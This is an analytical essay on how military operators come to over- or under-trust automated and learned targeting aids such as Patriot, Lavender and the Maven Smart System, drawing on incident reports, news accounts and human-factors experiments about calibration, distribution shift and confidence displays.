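Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system that can engage aircraft and missiles largely automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard. This case looks much more like misuse. Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, described it that way when he asked for an explanation, complaining of operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation".

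Researchers at the Army Research Laboratory spent the summer and autumn of 2004 looking for the causes. They read documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train and operate it. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) summarises the project's recommendations. The first two, which operators could not carry out on their own, were to redefine operators' roles so that they had meaningful oversight of the system, and to reconsider how much expertise people need to run such a lethal system.

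Hawley and colleagues describe the operator's position as a Catch-22. The Army automates a task because it expects the machine to do it better than people, and then asks people to notice when the machine is wrong. Automation also changes the job from controlling a process to supervising a computer, and people are poor at monitoring. Developers with little background in human performance tend to assume that automation is inherently beneficial. This closely matches Parasuraman and Riley's definition of abuse of automation, since the developers assign functions to machines without enough thought about how well people can perform the ones left to them.

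Training can have the same effect. Hawley and colleagues list lack of performance feedback among the weaknesses of poor training, and want air-defence training to move beyond its focus on crew drills. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". A crew that had practised 200 engagements, and seen the system classify the target correctly in all of them, would reasonably expect it to be right nearly every time. If it were right 95% of the time in a crowded sky, the crew would trust it too much, but their trust would match all the evidence their trainers gave them.

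Misuse and abuse can therefore both describe the same shootdown. Calling it misuse means judging what the crew did against what they should have done given the system's real reliability, while abuse can explain why they did it. The remedies differ. Telling operators to trust Patriot less would treat the problem as one of attitude, and might lead a crew to hold fire on a real missile. The laboratory's recommendations would instead help operators tell good classifications from bad ones. The Defense Science Board also wanted Patriot to move away from a "fully automated philosophy", which is again a decision for people above the crew.

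One way to separate the two causes is to ask whether another crew with the same role, training and equipment would probably have done the same thing. If so, replacing or blaming the crew would achieve little. Vane's request followed several friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot units, which suggests a shared cause. But the recommendations are better evidence of what the researchers thought would prevent future errors than of what caused each shootdown. Even a badly trained crew can make a mistake that most crews with the same training would have avoided.

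### Lavender, from 2023

Lavender is a decision-support system that the Israeli military has used during its war in Gaza to search databases for suspected combatants and recommend them as targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with anonymous intelligence officers, that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, knowing that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify combatants and said that its analysts examined targets independently.

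Kahn and colleagues give a third account, citing a later news report by Elizabeth Dwoskin (2024). They write that the story about approvals within seconds was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. The evidence for all three accounts is thin. The first depends on anonymous officers, the second on the institution they accused, and Kahn and colleagues discuss the matter only in a footnote. The first and third accounts could both be true, since officers working under a rule that accepts a known error rate have less reason to spend long on each case.

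It matters which account is right, because the categories assume that the operator has a choice. If officers were free to reject recommendations but approved them after a glance, they may have been misusing Lavender. If a rule required them to approve every target above a certain confidence level, their trust explains little, because an officer who thought Lavender was hopeless would have approved the same strikes as one who thought it was nearly infallible. Kahn and colleagues similarly attribute automation bias mainly to human error, except where official procedures tell operators to follow the software's recommendations unthinkingly.

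Commanders' trust explains little either, if they knew the error rate. The rule for the gunner shows what accepting it would imply. Approving a strike when 90% of recommendations are right gives the lower expected loss only if

F / E < 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

where *F* is now the cost of striking a wrongly identified person and *E* the cost of letting a combatant go. A commander who approves such strikes as a matter of policy is acting as if killing the wrong person is less than nine times as bad as missing a combatant. The calculation leaves out bystanders, whose deaths would count against the strike even when the identification was right.

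A commander could correctly believe the 10% figure and still set a threshold that others consider indefensible. That commander's trust in Lavender would be calibrated, so "misuse" in the sense of over-reliance due to overtrust would not apply. "Abuse" would cover reducing an officer's check to a formality, but it does not quite fit because the term concerns harm to human performance, and the main objection to the policy is the harm to the people it kills. The dispute would be about how commanders weighed those lives, and measuring trust cannot settle that.

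### A school in Minab, 2026

No official inquiry into strikes in the 2026 Iran war has published a finding that people relied wrongly on an AI aid. The closest case is a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February, the first day of the war. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two American cruise missiles killed 157 people there, 123 of them children. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the results of its own investigation.

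Press accounts of that investigation differ. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and blamed human error. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a later Bloomberg investigation, in which people involved in the review said that some Central Command staff had too much confidence in the recommendations of the Maven Smart System, the American targeting software. They also said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven recommended it as a target.

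If these sources are right, over-reliance was one cause among several. Maven was using a record that people had failed to update, so the fault lay at least partly in the data. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Those would be organisational failures. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), by the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, argues more generally for "a shift in focus from tools to structures", including whether the pace of operations leaves time to verify targets. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the case can't count as an established example of misuse.

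### Judging with hindsight

Hindsight makes misuse and disuse look more obvious than they were. Readers who know that Flight 655 was an airliner can easily mistake its Mode III signal for an identification, which may be how the story arose that Aegis had identified it as one. But both airliners and Iranian military aircraft transmitted that signal, and the crew had about seven minutes between first detecting the aircraft and firing.

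Even reviewers with the same evidence disagreed about what the crew should have done. Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal, and sent the air-defence adviser a non-punitive letter of censure. Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive and recommended withdrawing the letter, and the Secretary of Defense agreed. Both reviewers thought the captain had acted reasonably on what he knew. Strategy-graded reliance, which judges a decision by the information available at the time, supports their view of the captain. It is less favourable to the adviser, who could have checked the correct altitude on his console in a moment.

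How other people judged the same situation at the time is a better test than hindsight. The frigate *Sides* was nearby and tracked the same aircraft. Its captain recalled judging that the aircraft was not a threat, partly because it was not emitting a fighter's radar signals and partly because of how close it would pass to his ship. One of his crew concluded that it was a civilian flight. This suggests that the aircraft could have been identified correctly at the time. However, it was heading towards *Vincennes*, which was in a gun battle, so the two crews did not face the same decision. The officers of *Sides* also gave their accounts after they knew what the aircraft was.

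### Errors that leave no accident

Accidents also give a distorted picture of how common misuse and disuse are. Suppose an aid recommends 100 targets, 90 of them genuine, and commanders consider striking a wrong target five times as bad as letting a genuine one go. If letting a genuine target go counts as a loss of 1, an officer who accepts every recommendation has a loss of 50, and one who rejects them all has a loss of 90. By the expected-loss standard, the first officer is right to rely on the aid and the second is disusing it. But the first officer's 10 wrong strikes could lead to ten inquiries, each finding that someone had trusted a faulty recommendation, while the second officer's decisions might lead to none. If commanders considered a wrong strike twenty times as bad, accepting every recommendation would mean a loss of 200, and the second officer would be right to reject them.

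Disuse can also end in disaster, for instance when a crew ignores a correct missile warning. More often, it leads to a slower decision or a missed opportunity that nobody records, so we cannot tell from famous accidents whether soldiers rely on aids too much or too little. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", because without checks nobody can tell if the tools are making things better or worse.

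Disuse is also harder to check than misuse. After a strike, analysts can sometimes establish whether the target was genuine. When an officer rejects a recommendation, there may be no strike to assess, and the military may never learn whether the aid was right. Measuring disuse would require following up a sample of rejected recommendations with intelligence the officers did not have at the time.

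## What changes when the aid is a learned system?

Operators can learn how far to trust an aid only if they eventually find out when it was wrong. Calibrated trust depends on that assumption and on three others, which researchers who worked with pumps and autopilots seldom needed to spell out:

- The aid's capability is stable enough for people to learn it.
- Users can recognise the conditions that change it.
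- Errors become visible.
- The aid stays the same, so experience with it remains a good guide.

The US Navy's F/A-18 fighter comes close to meeting all four. The Navy instructs pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the right angle more reliably than they can (Kahn 2025, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*). Launches are much alike, everyone on deck can see a bad one, and the computer runs the same program until engineers replace it.

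A learned aid is an automated aid whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. Examples include software that picks out tanks in drone video and a language model that answers an officer's questions. Any of the four assumptions can fail for such an aid.

### How many outcomes does an operator need?

Suppose an aid labels vehicles correctly 80% of the time, and an operator tries to discover this by counting verified outcomes, meaning labels that someone has later confirmed as right or wrong. To estimate a success rate *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, the operator needs about

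n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

outcomes. With *p* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.1, this comes to 61.5, so the operator needs 62. That only places the rate somewhere between about 70% and 90%. Cutting the margin to 5 points takes 246 outcomes.

With an aid like the earlier classifier, which did badly in snow, the operator also needs to know the rate in each kind of situation. Suppose five yes-or-no conditions matter: snow, darkness, a partly hidden vehicle, a damaged vehicle, and a distant camera. They combine into 2⁵ = 32 situations, which at 62 outcomes each requires 1,984 outcomes. An operator who learned whether one label a day was correct would need nearly five and a half years to collect them.

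Even this assumes that every situation is equally common. If each condition holds in one case out of five, independently of the others, all five hold together in one case out of 3,125. Collecting 62 such cases would take about 194,000 outcomes.

The task is easier if each condition lowers the success rate by a fixed amount, regardless of the others. The operator then needs to learn only six numbers, a starting rate and five effects, and about 370 outcomes spread evenly over the situations give roughly the same precision. The engineers who built a simple device may be able to tell whether its weaknesses add up like this. For a learned aid, someone has to test combinations of conditions to find out, which takes much of the effort that the simpler pattern would otherwise avoid.

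Noticing a collapse in the aid's accuracy also takes far fewer checked outcomes than measuring that accuracy. A few weeks of checking can reveal a collapse, but not a moderate decline. Suppose an operator thinks the aid is equally likely to be right 60% or 30% of the time. Each correct label halves the odds of the lower rate, and each wrong one multiplies them by 1.75. If the true rate is 30%, 20 typical outcomes will include 6 correct labels and 14 wrong ones, which make the odds about 39 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. For a fall from 80% to 70%, 20 typical outcomes give odds of less than 2 to 1.

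### Project Maven in new places

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which American forces used in the Iran war. Most of what the public knows about its accuracy comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote the book *Project Maven* (2026).

Manson recounts in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026) that developers first trained the algorithms on things like wedding cakes and bridal veils. The early algorithms mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus, and operators stopped using them. This was disuse only if the software would have helped, which seems doubtful at that stage. However, Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a report that a week after combat trials began, the algorithm identified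 people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. Both accounts could be true, because an algorithm can be right most of the time and still make a few mistakes so absurd that people stop using it.

*Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that models which succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of yellow dust. An operator who had correctly learned to expect 70% in Afghanistan would have overestimated the models' success rate by 40 percentage points on arriving in the Philippines.

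This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a learned aid was trained on and the data it receives in use. It is probably mostly covariate shift, the simplest kind. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) defines this as a change in the inputs but not in the right answer for any given input. A person in front of jungle, for example, is still a person. But training shapes an aid's behaviour only for the sort of input in the training data. If every person in the training images stood on yellow ground, a model that relied on contrast with yellow would score as well as one that relied on body shape, and nobody could tell the two apart until the background changed.

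The algorithms had even more difficulty in Ukraine. Manson told The Wire China that in 2022 they could not recognise objects in snow or tell when a tank had lost its turret, so they could not assess battle damage. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The Americans collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian columns heading for Kyiv, and had their contractors retrain the algorithms. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson describes the retraining as happening overnight. The scores began to recover, although Manson adds that this took time.

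The best-known figures date from early 2024. Bloomberg reported, according to the Kyiv Independent, that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. These figures suggest that Maven's success rate can halve when the weather changes, but they are poor evidence of what it can do now, because contractors have kept changing the software since then.

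More recent reports give fewer numbers. Manson told The Wire China that the military has collected a huge amount of imagery of Chinese ships since 2023 and that an algorithm can now recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson also said that accuracy at sea is still lower than anyone would want. When a boat has only one camera, a drop of ocean spray can interfere with tracking. Nearly all the published figures, old and new, come from one reporter's sources, many of whom built or used the system, so outsiders have little to check them against.

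Konaev, Huang and Chahal of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote in *Trusted Partners* (2021) that machine learning systems were largely not ready for operational use, partly because they were unreliable in new situations. By September 2026, the number of personnel using the Pentagon's Maven Smart System had grown to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A month later, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). New users in new places will work in different conditions from those in which earlier users learned what to expect from it.

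### What an accuracy figure leaves out

*Point, click, destroy* also reports that long after its introduction in Ukraine, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. This matters at least as much as the 60%. If an area of 100 square kilometres contains 100 enemy vehicles, software that finds 60% of them produces 60 correct detections and 1,000 incorrect ones, so fewer than 6% of its detections are correct.

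Human checking helps, but most accepted targets could still be false. If analysts correctly judged 84% of the genuine detections and 84% of the false ones, they would accept about 50 genuine detections and 160 false ones, so only about 24% of the accepted targets would be real. This calculation combines figures that probably describe different versions of the software, and it allows for only one look at each detection, so it doesn't estimate how often real strikes go wrong. But it shows why an operator who has heard only that a system is "60% accurate" cannot work out how much to trust a detection.

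The Maven team struggled to say whether its algorithms were better than people. Manson told The Wire China that the team lacked a baseline for human performance, and argued that the comparison was unfair anyway, because software could search far more territory than any person and bring up objects for people to check. The software could be much better than people on particular tasks, though it could be nearly useless in another country. *Point, click, destroy* describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it found him in less than a second.

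### Retraining and drift

The overnight retraining in 2022 was good engineering, but it also made users' experience of the software out of date. An operator who stopped using it in the first snow of the war would have been right to do so that week, but perhaps wrong to still be avoiding it a month later. Lee and See pointed out about older machines that people who have stopped using an aid see no evidence of its improvement.

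An update can also make an aid worse in places where it used to do well, because retraining adjusts the whole model rather than one rule. Training on images of Russian tanks in snow may improve a model's scores near Kyiv but leave its scores in the Philippines unchanged or even lower them, so someone has to check after each update. If contractors update a model every month, the 62 outcomes needed to measure its success rate have to arrive within that month, as do the 2,000 needed to measure it separately in 32 situations.

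Leaving a model alone doesn't solve the problem. Manson mentions "algorithmic drift", a tendency for algorithms to become less accurate over time. An unchanged model still gives the same answers to the same inputs. When its accuracy falls, the reason is usually that conditions no longer match the training data, for example because an army has repainted its vehicles, welded cages onto its tanks or started moving troops in civilian vans.

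### Mistakes where people don't expect them

An operator cannot gather 2,000 outcomes, so people see an aid succeed at one task and guess what else it can do. That works well enough with human colleagues, because a person who can do calculus can nearly always do arithmetic.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make these guesses about language models. They asked people online how likely a model was to answer a given question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. When they did, their revisions followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict. People were more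 likely to revise their estimate after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

People's expectations did not always match what the models could do. People who saw Llama-2 correctly work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do a basic sum, which it got wrong. Llama-2 also kept track of which football player had swapped positions in one question but failed on an almost identically worded one.

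Vafa and colleagues show that a better model can serve its users worse. In their example, one model can answer only arithmetic questions, and another can also answer multivariable calculus questions but not single-variable ones. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. A user who works out the first model's limits asks it only the arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. A user who sees the second model do well concludes that it is good at mathematics, asks it all 300 questions, and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, the second user is worse off than the first.

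Their test with real models supports this more weakly than the abstract suggests. They scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. GPT-4 scored best when right and wrong answers counted equally (0.569), but worst of eight models when wrong answers counted 99 times as much (0.379). Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored best at that weighting (0.392). With weights that unequal, the score is roughly people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong. On average, people thus gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of success on the questions it failed, and Alpaca about 61%. The difference is small, and failing less often barely raises a model's score at these weights. If one model fails 20 questions in 100 and another fails 60, at those rates people would wrongly trust about 12 answers from the first and 37 from the second.

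People found GPT-4's mistakes no easier to predict than those of a far weaker model. Both models are now old, and Vafa and colleagues expect people's guesses to change as they gain experience, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to today's systems.

Image recognition can fail in equally surprising places. Konaev and colleagues cite the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The software recognised pedestrians with high accuracy in simulations, but it was not very good at recognising people who behaved unexpectedly, for instance by jaywalking or walking beside a bicycle. A human driver easily recognises a woman pushing a bicycle as a person. An operator who assumed that the software could do so just as easily would pay less attention in the very cases where it needed supervision.

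### Confident and plausible errors

Many classifiers can only assign labels from a fixed list. A classifier trained only on tanks, trucks and buses must divide its confidence among those three, so it may label a tractor a tank with 95% confidence. That score reflects how much more the tractor resembles a tank than a truck or a bus. The classifier cannot flag the tractor as unfamiliar unless its developers provide a way to do so.

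Such errors are also hard to spot. Kahn and colleagues observe that AI errors now often take the form of plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures, which they give as one reason people worry more about automation bias than about aversion. An operator can see that a cloud is not a school bus, but one in a hurry could easily accept a tractor labelled as a tank when the image is blurred and the score is high.

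An aid can therefore become more accurate while more of its errors go unnoticed. Suppose an early version makes 100 errors, mostly absurd ones, and the operator catches 90, leaving 10. A later version makes only 30, but they are plausible and the operator catches half, leaving 15. The operator is no more careless than before. Someone who judges the aid by the errors they notice will see 15 instead of 90 and conclude that it is six times better.

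### When nobody confirms the answer

In the juice-pasteurisation experiments, the effects of a failing pump soon became noticeable, but learned aids in the field often give answers that nobody checks. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) proposes a way to automatically detect changes in a model's inputs, known as covariate shift, and notes that this is the only kind of shift anyone can identify when the true answers are unavailable.

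This leaves out a kind of change that matters a good deal in war. Suppose a classifier labels pickup trucks as civilian and is nearly always right until the enemy starts moving fighters in pickups. The pictures look the same as before, so no test of the pictures can detect the change, and people will notice it only if they learn who was in the trucks.

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach found that both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected their trust. An operator who cannot observe outcomes would have only the stated accuracy, which developers usually measure on data much like the training data. In three experiments reported in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (2021), Lu and Yin found that when feedback on a model's performance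 was limited, people judged the model partly by how often it agreed with them.

How often a person agrees with an aid is a reasonable but limited clue to the aid's accuracy. Suppose a person is right on 95% of easy cases and the person's errors are independent of the aid's. On those cases, the person will agree 86% of the time with an aid that is right 90% of the time, and 59% of the time with one that is right 60% of the time. The person can therefore tell the two aids apart without knowing any of the true answers. But this only measures the aid on cases where the person hardly needs it. A learned aid that does well on those cases may not do well on hard ones, and if the person and the aid make the same mistakes, their agreement will make the aid seem more accurate than it is.

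Chiang and Yin (2021) studied human reliance on models under covariate shift in *You'd Better Stop!*. *To Err Is AI!*, a 2024 paper on helping people rely on AI appropriately, cites their work for the point that users commonly receive advice on data unlike the training data. Far more studies examine people using aids with a fixed error rate, and Konaev and colleagues similarly found much less work on trust in AI than on trust in older automation.

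Speed makes checking harder. According to GZERO Media (2026), the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Manson says there that people are losing the ability to verify the output because the process moves so fast. If users check fewer cases in the moment and nobody reviews the cases later, they will see few errors even if there are many.

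Confirming that a detection is correct can also be the wrong check. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 raid in Syria against the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that American analysts had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but that was no reason to believe the people in it were enemies.

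Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (2026), a version of the same investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, adds that the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that the algorithms assisted remains classified. Outsiders therefore cannot compare strikes that used Maven with similar ones that did not, and a rise in civilian deaths after Maven's introduction does not show that Maven caused it.

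### Does varying reliability make people more careful?

One of the best-known experiments on automation seems somewhat reassuring. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults flew a simple flight simulation for two hours in total. They steered with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while an automated monitor checked four gauges for faults. The monitor corrected most of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block, and the participants had to catch the rest.

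For half the participants, the monitor caught the same number of the 16 faults in every block, 14 for some and 9 for the rest. For the other half, the number alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. The monitors caught about 72% of faults on average in both halves, so only the pattern of reliability differed.

After the fourth block, participants whose monitor's reliability kept changing caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while the group with constant reliability still caught few. Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the monitor caught 14 faults or 9. Moray argued that operators in complacency experiments had probably checked about as often as was optimal, but this is harder to apply to people whose monitor missed seven faults every ten minutes.

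*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 participants. After about 20 minutes, people caught fewer automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently whether reliability varied or not, so the complacency depended on having other work to do, as operators in a command post usually do.

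Learned aids vary a great deal, but this may not keep their users alert as variation seemed to in the experiment. There, the monitor's reliability changed every ten minutes, and anyone who looked at the gauges could see a missed fault. A learned aid is more likely to perform steadily for months on a home training range and then change when the unit deploys. This resembles what happened to the constant group at the end of the experiment, when the researchers switched the monitor off for the last two blocks. Those participants improved after it failed completely, but still did not reach the level of the others. A drop in reliability from 80% to 60% is also harder to notice than complete failure.

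Whether people can see the aid's errors probably matters more than whether its reliability varies. In Holland and colleagues' experiment with coloured squares, participants got little feedback, and their stated trust hardly changed even when the aid went from useless to perfect.

### An enemy who chooses the conditions

Konaev and colleagues point out that the military environment is inherently adversarial, and that opponents can pollute an aid's training data or craft inputs that trick it. In a well-known demonstration, researchers made an algorithm mistake a picture of a turtle for a gun by changing pixels in ways the human eye couldn't see.

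A person who looks at the picture still sees a turtle, so human checking is a good defence when this kind of trick causes a false alarm. It is a poor defence when the trick hides something, because if Maven searches a region and people check only what it finds, they never see a tank it missed.

An enemy can also exploit an aid without altering any images. Suppose software finds 60% of tanks in clear weather and 30% in snow, and it snows one day in five. If tanks move equally on all days, the software finds 54% of them. If the enemy discovers the weakness and moves tanks only when it snows, the rate drops to 30%, even though the software is the same and it snows no more often. The operators' past experience was accurate, but they gained it against an enemy who did not yet know where the software failed. Publishing success rates by condition would help operators calibrate their trust, but it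 would also help the enemy choose when to move tanks.

### Older automation varied too

These problems all predate machine learning. Army researchers studying combat identification wrote in 2003 that the reliability of such aids varied in ways users could not predict. Gunners could not see how many friendly vehicles nearby carried working equipment, and the identification supervisor on the *Vincennes* could not see which aircraft had sent a reply. Enemies also deceived machines long before learned systems were in use.

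Kahn (2025) emphasises the continuity between learned systems and earlier automation. The essay traces a progression from the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which calculated when to release bombs, through laser guidance and GPS to today's target recognition, with each step moving more of the work from the operator to the machine. On this view, militaries may be better placed than companies to handle AI, since they have decades of experience with complex automation and can control how they train and test users.

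Learned aids differ from older ones mostly in degree. More conditions affect their performance, their developers change them more often, and a language model is used for so many tasks that no one can list them all. Older systems also had problems with updates, deception and hidden errors.

Even the people who build a learned aid cannot work out its weaknesses from its design, and this does seem new in kind. An engineer who knew how the gunners' device worked could list most of the ways it might fail to identify a friend: the vehicle had no equipment, the equipment was broken, or something blocked the signal. Soldiers could learn that list in an afternoon and use it to predict failures in places where nobody had tried the device. Lee and See call this kind of knowledge "process". Maven's developers, by contrast, learned which conditions the software could not handle by seeing it fail in them.

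The distinction between conventional and learned aids is not perfectly sharp. Nobody seems to have foreseen how the *Vincennes*'s system would handle a change of track number, but engineers could afterwards trace the fault to a procedure and rewrite it. With a learned aid, they can add images of turretless tanks to the training data and retrain, but they have to test it again to find out whether that worked.

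An army could do testing on that scale, though no single operator could. If one in a hundred of Maven's 100,000 users checked whether two detections a month were correct, the American military would collect 2,000 verified outcomes monthly. Someone would have to record the conditions each time and restart the count after every update.

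## Can an aid show its users when to rely on it?

Learning where an aid fails can take thousands of checked outcomes, far more than one operator will see. The people who build and test the aid can collect that many. To pass on what they find, they can display a confidence figure beside each label, make the aid withhold doubtful labels, attach explanations, train users on its mistakes, or forbid its use in untested conditions.

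### Confidence on the display

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a confidence display with 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with an aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its continually updated confidence. The second group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working.

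The researchers told the pilots that the aid used a neural network, but this was a cover story, according to *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 experiments. The confidence figures therefore came from the researchers, who presumably made them informative. The experiment shows that pilots can use good confidence information, but it does not show that a real neural network would supply it.

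Wrong advice from an aid can be worse than no advice. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with no icing aid, a display of the aircraft's condition, or a display of what to do about it. Either display helped when its information was accurate, but inaccurate information left pilots worse off than those with no aid, especially when it came as a command.

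Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, varied how well an AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Their 110 participants watched coloured dots scroll past for three seconds and named the most common of four colours. They then saw the AI's answer and confidence, could revise their own answer, and learned the correct one. The study measured separation as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

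| AI's accuracy | Separation of right from wrong | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People did as well with the less accurate AI in the last row, which was right 66% of the time, as with the best of the others, because they could tell when to ignore it. They came fairly close to the ideal score of about 84%, which a person would get by following the AI whenever it was right and being right 53% of the time when it was wrong. But these participants received the correct answer after each of 100 trials, so they could learn what the confidence figures meant. Soldiers in the field seldom get such feedback.

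Other experiments found smaller benefits. Wischnewski and colleagues report that showing confidence levels helped people calibrate their trust in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), but that showing the probability of each possible answer did not help in another experiment. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), displaying the AI's confidence reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, and left accuracy about the same.

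### Whose calibration?

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the labels it marks "90%" are right. A user's trust can be well calibrated even when the model is not, for example if the user has learned that in snow only 55% of the labels marked "90%" are right. A user who ignores accurate confidence scores may still trust the model too much or too little.

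Suppose the vehicle classifier displays 95% in clear weather, where that is its true accuracy, and 90% in snow, where it is right only 55% of the time. An operator who recognises 80% of vehicles by eye in any weather follows the classifier whenever its figure is above 80%. With snow in 30% of the images, the operator gets 83% of them right. If the display showed 55% in snow, the operator would use their own eyes there and get

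0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 90.5%

right. The misleading figure causes misuse in an operator who is using the display exactly as its makers intended.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People adopted its advice in 40% of cases when the displayed confidence was too low, 57% when it was accurate and 70% when it was too high. By the researchers' measures, the overconfident display raised misuse from 28% to 41%, and the underconfident one raised disuse from 73% to 83%. Advice improved people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points with the accurate display, but by only 7.2 with the overconfident one and 6.5 with the underconfident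 one. Only about a quarter of the people with a misleading display correctly identified which way it was wrong.

Calibration alone doesn't make a display useful. A classifier that is right 83% of the time would be calibrated if it marked every label "83%", but that wouldn't help its users do better than Operator A, who trusted every label equally.

### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

Many classifiers produce a raw score for each possible label and convert the scores to probabilities. With two labels whose scores differ by 3, the usual formula gives the higher one a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. Engineers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a single number, chosen to make confidence match accuracy on images held back from training. In this example, dividing by 2 reduces the gap to 1.5 and the confidence to about 82%.

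But if those images contain no snow, the correction contains no information about snow. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites Guo and colleagues, who showed in 2017 that temperature scaling works well on familiar data, and Ovadia and colleagues, who found in 2019 that such corrections fall short when the data change. Ensembles, which average the answers of several models, did better in the tests by Ovadia's group.

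The problem persists in recent models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures, adding artificial cloud, sensor noise or blur at five levels of severity. On clean pictures, the models were right 84% of the time on average, and their confidence was close to their accuracy. Their accuracy fell to 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the highest, and nearly all became overconfident. Models pretrained on satellite and aerial images became more overconfident than those pretrained on ordinary photographs. At the middle level of cloud, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 40 points for models pretrained on satellite and aerial images and 24 for those pretrained on photographs.

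Temperature scaling did not reduce either gap. Averaging five classifiers helped somewhat at moderate severity, but made at least one model worse in the heaviest cloud. A different kind of classifier roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean pictures. Lehmann and colleagues used artificial damage and did not retrain the main body of each model, so the exact figures may not hold for a system in use. The direction of the error is still worrying, because the models' confidence became less trustworthy as their answers did.

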